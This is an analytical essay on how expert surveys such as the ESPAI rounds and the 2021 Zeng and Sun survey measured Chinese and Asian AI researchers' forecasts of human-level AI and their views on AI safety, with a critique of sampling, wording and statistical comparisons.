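# Chinese AI Researchers' Views on AI Progress and Safety, and How to Survey Them

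## The question and the 2016 expert survey

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI), AI researchers mostly answer questions about when AI will match or exceed human ability, how dangerous it could become, and how much research should go into making it safe. It is not yet clear how AI researchers in China would answer any of these questions.

China trains and employs a large share of the world's AI researchers, but most evidence about expert opinion on AI comes from questionnaires written in English by people in the United States or Britain. Müller and Bostrom worked from Oxford on *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The longest-running series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project in Berkeley, California. Its first round, in 2016, is the natural one to adapt for China. Grace's team repeated it with almost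 identical questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so new answers from China could be compared with those from four earlier rounds.

The forecasts may well be wrong. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace calls them rough estimates and says another reason to collect them is that a survey can test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe. A survey can also test claims about what Chinese researchers believe. Even if its forecasts are wrong, a survey can measure opinion well as long as the right people answer it and understand the questions in the same way.

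### Three groups under one name

The phrase "Chinese AI researchers" runs together three populations:

- people who do AI research in China, wherever they studied;
- people who studied in China and now do research abroad;
- Chinese students and practitioners who work with AI but do not publish research.

These groups have overlapping backgrounds but differ in employer, working language, news sources, and the risks they face in speaking freely, all of which might shape their opinions. A finding about Chinese graduates in American laboratories may not hold for their former classmates in Beijing.

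The 2016 expert survey groups people working in China with graduates of Chinese universities who are now abroad. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) used the country where respondents did their undergraduate degrees as a proxy for country of origin, and they note that many of their Asian respondents now study or work outside Asia. A graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing counts under China even if she works in California, and a professor in Shanghai with an American undergraduate degree counts under the United States. The finding that respondents from Asia expected human-level machines decades sooner than North Americans did therefore compares people by where they earned their first degrees.

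The survey left out people who do not publish, including engineers at companies that keep their work private, so this gap may be widening. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the 2024 round, Grace's team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

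### Whom the survey reached

The sampling frame for the 2016 expert survey, meaning the list of people from which it drew its sample, was everyone who had a paper at either of two machine learning conferences in 2015, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Grace and her co-authors emailed 1,634 of them and offered them money to complete an online questionnaire that took about 12 minutes. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 people (21%) replied. Of these, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry.

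Anyone can check who belongs in a frame like this, and the organizers do not have to decide who counts as an expert. But it covers only machine learning, which is one part of AI. Grace and colleagues answered this objection by comparing their results with a 2017 survey by Walsh, which put an almost identical question about human-level machines to a broader group. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning authors. The groups gave similar dates, but they could still hold different views on safety.

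Of the researchers invited, 79% did not reply. This could cause non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't in ways that bear on its subject. A large number of replies does not correct this bias. Researchers who worry about AI might be more likely to answer a questionnaire on its risks, for instance, so the organizers did not mention the survey's content or goals in the invitation email. They also kept the questionnaire short and the answers confidential.

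Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 406 respondents and a random 399 people who had not responded. (They do not explain why 406 exceeds the 352 replies.) People with first degrees from Asia made up 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents were more junior (8.6 years since starting the PhD, against 11.1) and less cited, and fewer were women (5% against 10%). Grace and colleagues call such differences small. Several are statistically significant, though neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines. The comparison can rule out a large distortion from the measured traits, but it cannot detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers.

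A 21% response rate is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and rates were lower for long invitation lists and for specialists such as scientists. The rate fell to 17%, then 15%, then 10% in later ESPAI rounds, as the organizers invited many more people.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

The main forecasting question was about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the definition respondents saw: HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist even if custom or law kept every human worker employed.

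This is a stricter standard than the one in the earlier Oxford survey. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could handle "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while the 2016 definition required machines to do "every task" "better and more cheaply". Other things being equal, a stricter definition should give later dates, and the 2016 date was later. The median Oxford respondent gave an even chance by around 2040 to 2050, compared with 2057 for the most similar question in 2016.

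Some respondents instead forecast the full automation of labor. They first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, and finally considered all occupations together. Full automation of labor is the point at which every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, concerns whether such machines could exist, not whether anyone uses them.

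To combine the forecasts, Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, each pairing a number of years with a probability, and fitted a smooth curve through them (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution). They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, the aggregate is

F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

and the headline figure is the value of t at which F(t) reaches 50%. It came out at 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation of labor. The 10% points were 9 and 20 years.

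That 77-year gap is hard to reconcile with the definitions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts holds that HLMI logically cannot come before full automation, yet respondents placed it much earlier. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the next two rounds, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know why. Thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious, or they may not see an occupation as a set of tasks.

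Either way, this sensitivity to wording is a risk when translating the questions into Chinese. Two wordings that look nearly equivalent in English produced answers three generations apart among researchers from the same conferences. A small error in translating "task" or "occupation" could therefore create an apparent national difference that comes only from the wording.

The forecasts have also changed since 2016. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2047 in the 2023 round and, according to Portfolio, 2042 in the December 2024 round. Chinese researchers' answers should therefore be compared with answers from elsewhere in the same year.

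### The question blocks

Grace and colleagues developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. The questionnaire had eight blocks, in roughly this order:

| Block | What respondents estimated or judged |
|---|---|
| Timing of human-level AI | The date of HLMI directly; the automation of occupations; or how far their own subfield had come toward human-level performance, for extrapolation |
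| Intelligence explosion | The chance of much faster technological progress, and of machines vastly better than people at all professions, within 2 and 30 years of HLMI; whether the argument for a rapid feedback loop is broadly correct |
| Long-run effects of HLMI | Probabilities, adding to 100%, for five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" |
| Inputs to progress | How much less AI would have advanced over the past decade with fewer researchers, costlier hardware, less data, less funding or fewer new algorithms |
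| Disagreement | How far they differ from the typical researcher on timing; whether concern about AI risk rests on misunderstandings |
| Narrow milestones | When 32 specific tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems |
| Safety | The importance, present value and difficulty of a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes; how much society should prioritize AI safety research |
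| Background | Demographic details, and how much they had already thought about these topics |

To forecast dates, half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by given years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the second produced later forecasts, and the 2016 team averaged over the two forms.

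The 2016 questionnaire covered danger mainly in its block of questions on long-run effects. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss. The questionnaire did not include a question about the probability of existential risk in those terms. The closest option was "extremely bad", the worst of five outcomes, for which the only example was human extinction. The median respondent gave it 5%. Later rounds added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts concedes that, with either wording, we can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for other disasters.

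The question on research priorities defined AI safety research as AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimize the potential risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their capabilities. The examples were work on making algorithms interpretable for the sake of safety, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), and policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits. Respondents then said whether society should prioritize such work more or less than it does now. In 2016, 48% said more and 12% said less. Because the comparison is with the present, the answers depend on how much safety research each respondent believes already exists, and researchers in Beijing and Berkeley may have quite different amounts in mind.

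The survey software assigned many of the questions at random, so each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, including four of the 32 milestones and three of the five questions on inputs. This let the survey cover far more questions in 12 minutes. Because the assignment was random, the people who got a given question were still an unbiased sample of everyone who replied.

The small number of respondents per question makes it harder to compare countries. Of the 211 respondents whom Grace and colleagues could group by region for the HLMI forecast, 36 (about 17%) had taken their first degree in China, second only to the 53 from the United States. The question on safety priorities went to 167 people, so if the proportion held, fewer than thirty of them had taken their first degree in China. Each milestone had between 24 and 52 respondents, of whom about four to nine would have done so.

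## What international surveys show about researchers educated in China and Asia

In the 2016 expert survey, the 36 respondents with first degrees from China gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 28 years, compared with 76 years for the 53 respondents with first degrees from the United States. By region, Grace and colleagues report 30 years for Asia (68 people) and 74 for North America (64 people). No other respondent characteristic they measured made nearly as much difference. They call the gap between their results and Walsh's tiny by comparison.

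The result seems to hold for Asia more broadly, although it is usually described as one about China. China accounted for 36 of the 68 Asian respondents and India for 20. If the 32 respondents from outside China had answered like Americans, the figure for Asia would have been well above 30 years. It was only two years above China's, so respondents from the rest of Asia probably gave dates not much later than the Chinese ones.

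### What a 44-year gap means

Each of these figures is the point at which a group's average probability curve crosses 50%. A minority of skeptics can move that point a long way, so it isn't necessarily the typical respondent's forecast.

The finding that Asians expect HLMI 44 years sooner than North Americans could reflect a disagreement among everyone or a larger bloc of doubters on one side. For example, suppose everyone educated in Asia gives HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, and the remaining probability of not having it halves every 30 years after that. If 60% of North Americans agree exactly and the other 40% see practically no chance this century, the North American average crosses 50% after about 78 years. That is close to the actual figure of 74, even though most people in the two groups hold identical views. Nobody knows whether the real answers looked like this.

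A regression in the same paper helps a little, because it starts from each person's own forecast. Grace and colleagues took the number of years at which each respondent's curve reached 50%, converted it to a logarithm and modeled it as

log(yearsᵢ) = a + b₁·genderᵢ + b₂·citationsᵢ + b₃·seniorityᵢ + b₄·question formatᵢ + regionᵢ + errorᵢ

Forecasts of this kind are very lopsided (some people answer in centuries), and taking the logarithm keeps the longest ones from dominating. The team also used a robust fitting method, which gives less weight to extreme answers. Differences on a log scale correspond to ratios between numbers of years, so a coefficient b multiplies the expected number of years by eᵇ.

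With Asia as the baseline, the coefficient for North America is 1.05 (standard error 0.21). Respondents educated in North America therefore gave horizons about 2.9 times as long as those educated in Asia with the same gender, citations, seniority and question format, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.3. For respondents educated in Europe, the ratio is about 1.7, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.6. Neither respondents educated in the Middle East nor the small remaining group differed detectably from those educated in Asia. Gender, citations and seniority had no detectable effect. Asking respondents for the year by which a given probability would be reached, instead of the probability by a given year, shortened horizons by about 29%.

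So the regional difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it doesn't come from Asian respondents being more junior or less cited. Its size is much less certain. The model also has no terms for China, current country of work, employer or subfield, any of which might explain part of the difference.

### The gap varies from job to job

The forecasts for occupations suggest that researchers educated in Asia don't simply expect everything sooner, because the difference isn't of similar size on every question. The table shows how many years after 2016 each group expected a job to have a 50% chance of being automatable. The last two columns give the difference and the ratio between North America and Asia.

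| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

Asians' and North Americans' forecasts for truck drivers were within five months of each other. Their forecasts for full automation of labor were 64 years apart, though part of that gap is due to the long time horizon. The ratio between those two forecasts was 1.6, lower than for retail sales. The ratio for HLMI was about 2.5, higher than for any of the jobs.

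The order of the regions also changes from job to job. The European group expected machines to replace truck drivers and surgeons later than the North American group did. The group educated in Asia expected machines to replace AI researchers 29 years later than the European group did, so it did not give the earliest date for the job on the list that respondents presumably know best.

These numbers come from few people. In 2016, only 97 respondents gave a forecast for full automation. Grace and colleagues don't break that number down by region, but if the shares were the same as for the HLMI question, about 31 were educated in Asia and about 17 in China.

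The Asian column also contains inconsistent forecasts, with the automation of AI researchers at 109 years and the automation of every occupation at 104. AI researcher is an occupation, so the second can't come before the first. If each respondent had answered both questions consistently, averaging could not have reversed the order. Some respondents must have contradicted themselves or skipped one question, or else the fitted curves distorted their answers. I would not draw conclusions about national character from differences of ten or fifteen years in this table.

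Question wording affected forecasts more than region did. The Asian group's forecast for full automation was 74 years later than its forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while the Asian and North American forecasts for HLMI differed by 44 years.

### Why the 36 can't stand for researchers in China

The 36 people all earned their first degrees in China, but Grace and colleagues don't say how many still work there. If people who left hold different views from those who stayed, whether because of emigration, foreign training or views they already held, the figure of 28 years combines two groups in unknown proportions.

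All 36 had also published at a leading English-language conference, and they answered in English. Chinese researchers who had published only elsewhere were not eligible, however senior they were.

The group is also small. Each of the 36 people contributes nearly three percentage points to the average curve at any date, so a handful with unusual views could shift the result by years. The difference from the United States is probably not an accident, given how strong the regional result is, but "28 years" is a poor estimate of anything a policymaker would care about, such as what AI researchers in China believed in 2016.

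### The gap in 2022, 2023 and 2024

In all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. They don't give the size of the difference for 2022. For 2023, when the sample was far larger, they report that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

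The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are based on different comparison groups, so they don't show that the gap shrank. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America alone, the region with the latest dates. The 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, including Europe and North America. Europeans fell between Asians and North Americans in 2016, so adding them to the comparison group makes the gap smaller even if nobody's opinion has changed.

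A rough calculation makes the two rounds comparable by treating the overall forecast as an average of the forecasts for people educated in Asia and for everyone else, weighted by the number of respondents. In 2016, the overall forecast was 45 years. Of the 211 respondents with a known region, 68 (32%) were educated in Asia, and their forecast was 30 years. This implies about 52 years for everyone else, a gap of 22 years. In 2023, the overall forecast was 24 years, and 624 of 1,609 respondents (39%) were educated in Asia. With a gap of 11 years, that implies about 17 years for those educated in Asia and 28 for everyone else.

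| | Asia | Everyone else | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 years | about 52 years | about 22 years | 1.7 |
| 2023 | about 17 years | about 28 years | 11 years | 1.6 |

The 50% points of averaged curves don't combine exactly like this, so the estimates could be off by several years. But they suggest that half or more of the apparent shrinkage comes from the change of comparison group. Much of the rest may be because everyone's horizon got shorter. The relative difference between Asia and the rest of the world seems to have hardly changed in seven years.

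The two rounds also differ in other ways. The 2023 team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues checked that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply in 2023. And 11 years is not a large difference for this survey, since switching between the two ways of asking for a date moved the 2023 forecast by 17 years.

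The growing share of respondents educated in Asia explains little of the shift toward earlier forecasts. That share rose by about seven percentage points between 2016 and 2023. With an 11-year gap between their forecasts and those of other respondents, this increase would bring the overall date forward by less than one year, while the actual change was 14 years.

The fourth round went out in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and the team analyzed 1,580 responses after dropping those from people it had invited by mistake. The forecast date for full automation of labor was 2098, compared with 2116 a year earlier, and the date for HLMI also moved closer. These headline figures pool all respondents, so they don't show whether the forecasts of researchers educated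 in Asia moved more or less than those of others.

### A Chinese breakdown may already be within reach

Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds compares regions but not countries, so the 2016 figure of 28 years is still the only forecast for China in the series' two journal papers. The 2023 data could support a much better forecast. If graduates of Chinese universities still made up about half of the Asian group, roughly 330 of them answered the HLMI question, nine times as many as in 2016.

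The team has published the anonymized responses, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces open-source code, written by Tom Adamczewski, that anyone can use to run new analyses. Separating out respondents educated in China would require the country of each respondent's first degree, which the public file may well have reduced to a region for anonymity. If so, the AI Impacts team could still run the comparison from its own records. This would take very little work compared with a new survey, so it seems worth requesting first. It couldn't replace a survey of researchers in China, because it would still group people by where they studied.

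### Benchmarks on safety

For views on safety, the ESPAI is mainly useful as a comparison for a new survey in China. The 2016 figures below come from Grace and colleagues and the 2023 figures mostly from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). "Russell's problem" is the danger that a very capable system pursues a goal that doesn't quite match what people want.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
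|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now | 48% | 70% |
| ... of which "much more" | 12% | 34% |
| Society should prioritize it less | 12% | 8% |
| Russell's problem is in the top two of five grades of importance | 39% | 54% |
| It is more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI | 8% | 31% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
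| The argument for an intelligence explosion is likely to be broadly correct | 29% | 29% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |

Support for safety research rose a great deal, mostly before the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted more of it had already reached 68% in the 2022 round, which closed that August. The share who answered "much more" nearly tripled between 2016 and 2023. Over the same period respondents became no more convinced of an intelligence explosion, and their median probability of disaster did not change. They seem to have changed their view of whether the danger is a proper subject for research more than their estimate of the danger itself. Even so, in 2023 only 31% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought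 it less valuable.

The choice of comparison year therefore affects how we interpret views on safety as well as forecast dates. If 60% of researchers in China now said they wanted more safety research, they would look more concerned than the 2016 respondents but less concerned than the 2023 respondents.

Answers to the later questions on human extinction varied with the wording. In 2023, respondents who estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%, even though one cause of an outcome can't be more probable than the outcome itself. A version limited to the next 100 years produced a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.

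Portfolio reports that the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in the 2024 round. The median doubled in a year while the mean rose by only about two points. This can happen because people tend to answer in round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across all three wordings in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

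Some other questions from 2023 would also be useful in China, because they separate kinds of concern that the word "safety" lumps together. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were:

- 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes;
- 79% for the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale;
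- 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses;
- 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations;
- 71% for worsening economic inequality.

Respondents were split on the speed of AI progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% chose the current speed. Grace and colleagues also found that 55% attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can evidently want more safety research and still think most public worry comes from confusion, so a survey needs to ask about both.

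### Asian answers on risk point both ways

The 2023 round is the only one in the series for which Grace and colleagues published regional results on the effects of HLMI. The table gives the median probability that each group put on each long-run outcome. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.)

| Outcome | First degree in Asia | In North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
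| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On this evidence, researchers educated in Asia are a little more optimistic. They assign higher probabilities to both good outcomes and a lower probability to a moderately bad one. The probability of the worst outcome is the same everywhere.

The order reverses on the question about human extinction, where the median answer was 10% among respondents who graduated in Asia and 5% among those who graduated in Europe or North America. Whether Asian researchers appear more or less worried about AI therefore depends on whether one cites the extinction question or the table above.

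The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The question about outcomes told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, while the extinction question didn't, so people who think HLMI is more likely or closer might give a higher probability of extinction without thinking HLMI itself is more dangerous. The extinction question also covered "severe disempowerment", which some people may not have had in mind when they chose "extremely bad". And because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. I read the regional evidence on catastrophe as showing no clear difference in either direction, though researchers educated in Asia certainly don't dismiss the risk.

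Regional results are missing for the question most directly about attitudes to safety, whether society should prioritize safety research more, although the answers exist. If the regional shares were the same as for the HLMI question, about 515 of the 1,329 people who answered the safety question in 2023 were educated in Asia, perhaps half of them in China. A group of 270 people educated in China would give a margin of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with about 18 for the 28 or so who probably answered in 2016.

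### Other international surveys and panels

A 2019 survey falls between the first two ESPAI rounds. Baobao Zhang, who co-authored the 2016 expert survey, and her colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. They reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). As Grace and colleagues summarize them, the median respondent gave HLMI a 20% chance of being extremely good for humanity, a 27% chance of being good on balance and a 2% chance of being extremely bad. The 2% is lower than the 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after, even though the venues were the same. The summary doesn't break the results down by country, so it provides another benchmark but no evidence about China.

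Expert panels are even less help, because they are small and their members come from many fields. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which Karger's team had 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk combined. The AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Splitting a panel this small by country would leave a few people in each group.

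A 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a larger panel. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian press report, gives its size as 272 experts from 37 countries, or about seven per country on average. Only some were AI researchers, and the rest included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Members came from Oxford, MIT, Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and several Australian institutions, including two people from one bank. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Such harm could mean over a million deaths, losses above 100 billion US dollars, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

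Even with more Chinese members, a panel like this would be a poor way to find out whether they see things differently. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings over several rounds. This may well improve the forecasts, but it can also reduce national differences, so the ratings experts gave before reading each other's reasoning would be better for studying those differences.

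## What surveys carried out in China show

Three surveys carried out in China between 2021 and 2024 were also open to people who don't publish at English-language conferences, but none drew a random sample of AI researchers. Only the 2021 survey asked when human-level AI would arrive. Its organizers concluded that Chinese scholars expect it later than foreign scholars do, which is the opposite of what the 2016 expert survey suggests.

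### Who answered the 2021 survey

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding director of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. He and Kang Sun, a research fellow at the Center, ran a 13-question survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Zeng and Sun explain in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* that they put it online for anyone to answer and posted the link to their contacts and in group chats on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions. Of the 1,049 questionnaires returned, 1,032 were valid.

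About 14% of the respondents were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI research and development at a technical level, for a total of 298 people in AI. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other professions. Results for "all participants" therefore mostly reflect the views of people outside AI.

The respondents also included 63 people with academic honors, such as fellows of the China Computer Federation, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Association of Automation, and scholars of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These four organizations invited them to take part. They are the only senior AI researchers in China for whom a survey reports separate results on these questions.

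Zeng and Sun published the results in 2023, but the answers date from before ChatGPT made the subject familiar. They see this as an advantage because respondents had heard less public debate about the terms.

### What respondents thought of strong AI

Zeng and Sun defined artificial general intelligence as AI that adapts to challenges in its environment and can complete every task that humans can, with human-level intelligence in all respects. They defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in all respects, and used "strong AI" to cover both.

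| Statement | All respondents | Honored group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | more than 76% of those in AI | 81% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69% | 76% |

Support for developing strong AI was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but this group had only 55 members. People in AI were less likely than others to say that strong AI poses an existential risk.

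Many respondents thought strong AI should be developed even though they believed it poses an existential risk. The published percentages correspond to 796 of the 1,032 respondents supporting development and 706 seeing an existential risk, so at least 470 (46%) must have held both views. In the honored group, at least half did. This overlap is visible only because the survey covered both questions.

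When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned that people might be unable to control strong AI. Many also worried about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. When asked about benefits, 73% wrote something positive, 4% saw no benefit, no clear benefit or more harm than good, and 23% left the question blank. The benefit they mentioned most often was higher productivity through machines that replace or enhance human work.

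A person who thinks strong AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity can say that it poses an existential risk, and so can a person who puts the chance at 60%. The 68% therefore doesn't show that these respondents were more worried than the machine learning authors in the ESPAI, who gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome.

### How precise the percentages are

The honored group's 72% is 44 of 61 people. Zeng and Sun don't report the counts, but 44 of 61 is the only fraction that rounds to their 72.13% in a group of 63 or fewer. The group's other percentages are consistent with 62 answers, so one or two people seem to have skipped questions.

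If the 61 were a random sample of all Chinese AI scholars with such honors, the usual 95% interval for the share p in a sample of n people would be

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.721 and n = 61, the standard error is 0.057, so the interval runs from about 61% to 83%, which easily includes the 68% found among all respondents. The survey therefore gives no good evidence that senior researchers are more worried than other people. It also doesn't support Zeng and Sun's remark that the honored group is "clearly" more likely to think humans are willing to coexist with strong AI. The honored group's figure of 76% has a margin of about 11 points on either side, and the figure for all respondents is within that margin.

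The real uncertainty is larger, because the 61 weren't a random sample. The four organizations may have approached people they knew were interested, and Zeng and Sun don't say how many declined.

Even this rough calculation isn't valid for the full sample. The formula applies only when participants are chosen at random, and here participation depended on who saw the link and cared enough to answer. The margin of less than 3 points that it gives for 68% of 1,032 people is therefore unreliable. Nobody knows how many people saw the link, so there is no response rate, and there is no list of non-respondents to compare with those who replied.

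The error from this can be far larger than 3 points. Suppose that half of the people who saw the link believed that strong AI poses an existential risk, and that they were twice as likely as the others to fill in the questionnaire. They would then make up two thirds of the respondents, close to the 68% that Zeng and Sun found. Even a hundred thousand replies would not reduce this error. The link also spread through the contacts of researchers at two centers that work on AI ethics, and these contacts may well have thought more about AI risk than most people.

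### Do Chinese scholars expect strong AI later?

Respondents chose when they expected someone to develop strong AI. The most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Most did not expect it within ten years. Zeng and Sun report that 89% of all respondents and 88% of those in AI chose a date, counting "after 2120" as a date.

Zeng and Sun compared these figures with Walsh's survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). On their reading, 90% of Walsh's AI experts believed that human-level AI would arrive by about 2109, and 90% of his robotics experts believed it would arrive by about 2118. The Chinese responses reached about the same percentage only at "after 2120", so Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars expected human-level AI somewhat later.

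But the two percentages measure different things, because Walsh's 90% is a probability rather than a share of experts. He asked each expert for the years by which the probability of human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The figure of 2109 is the median of the 90% years, so about half of his AI experts thought human-level AI was at least 90% likely by then.

The Chinese figure is a share of people:

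share = (respondents who chose any date, including "after 2120") / (all respondents to the question)

The 89% figure is the share of respondents who chose any date, so it doesn't show when they expected strong AI. It would be the same if they had all picked 2030. The remaining respondents, roughly one in nine, chose none of the dates, presumably because they thought strong AI would never arrive.

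Corvino and Li (2024) make the mistake worse in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, where they write that around 90% of the Chinese respondents believed strong AI would appear only "after 2120". The exact figure, 89%, also includes everyone who chose an earlier date, such as 2050.

Walsh's figures of 2109 and 2118 are rough. The last year his respondents could choose was 2100, followed by the options "after 2100" and "never", so a median of 2109 must depend on the year he assigned to "after 2100", which he doesn't give.

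A better comparison would be between the date by which half of the Chinese respondents expected strong AI and 2061, the median year by which Walsh's AI experts saw a 50% chance of it. Zeng and Sun say that more people placed strong AI after 2050 than before it. If that means a majority, the Chinese median is later than 2050, but it could be before or after 2061. Their evidence therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later.

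A 2016 poll described by Walsh allows a fairer comparison on whether strong AI is possible at all. Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, when they expected superintelligence, and 25% of the 80 who replied said never. In the honored Chinese group, which also consists largely of fellows of academic societies, 81% thought strong AI could be achieved. That is 6 points more than the 75% of Etzioni's respondents who did not say never, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Strong AI as Zeng and Sun defined it is also a lower bar than superintelligence, because a human-level system would be enough.

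The honored group made one forecast with a fixed date. Asked which animal's level autonomous AI could reach at most by 2030, the 62 who answered gave these replies:

- not achievable before 2030: 17 people;
- fruit fly: 13;
- rat: 10;
- marmoset, a small monkey: 5;
- zebrafish: 5;
- the roundworm *C. elegans*: 5;
- impossible: 4;
- human: 3.

Only about 5% of respondents expected human-level AI within nine years. The rest of the scale, which compares AI to animals, is hard to use. Even today's systems would be hard to place on it, since a program can write good software and still be worse than a fly at finding its way around a room.

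### The conflict with the 2016 result

Without the comparison with Walsh, much of the apparent conflict with the 2016 expert survey disappears, though the dates may still differ. In 2016, the forecast of respondents educated in China reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2044, while the 2021 respondents seem mostly to have chosen dates after 2050.

The 2021 sample included many people from outside AI, but this probably doesn't explain why its dates were later than the other survey's. In Walsh's survey, readers of a news website gave a median date of 2039 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, much earlier than AI experts did. If people outside AI in China also expect it sooner than experts do, including them would have made the overall date earlier. Zeng and Sun did find that respondents in AI and the other natural sciences were more likely than those in the humanities and other professions to say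 that strong AI would never arrive.

A difference between the AI researchers in the two surveys could matter more. The 2016 group consisted entirely of conference authors, whereas the 298 people in AI who answered in 2021 may have included students and engineers who had never published a paper. Authors at machine learning conferences may be more confident in their own methods than the rest of the field, though neither survey can test this.

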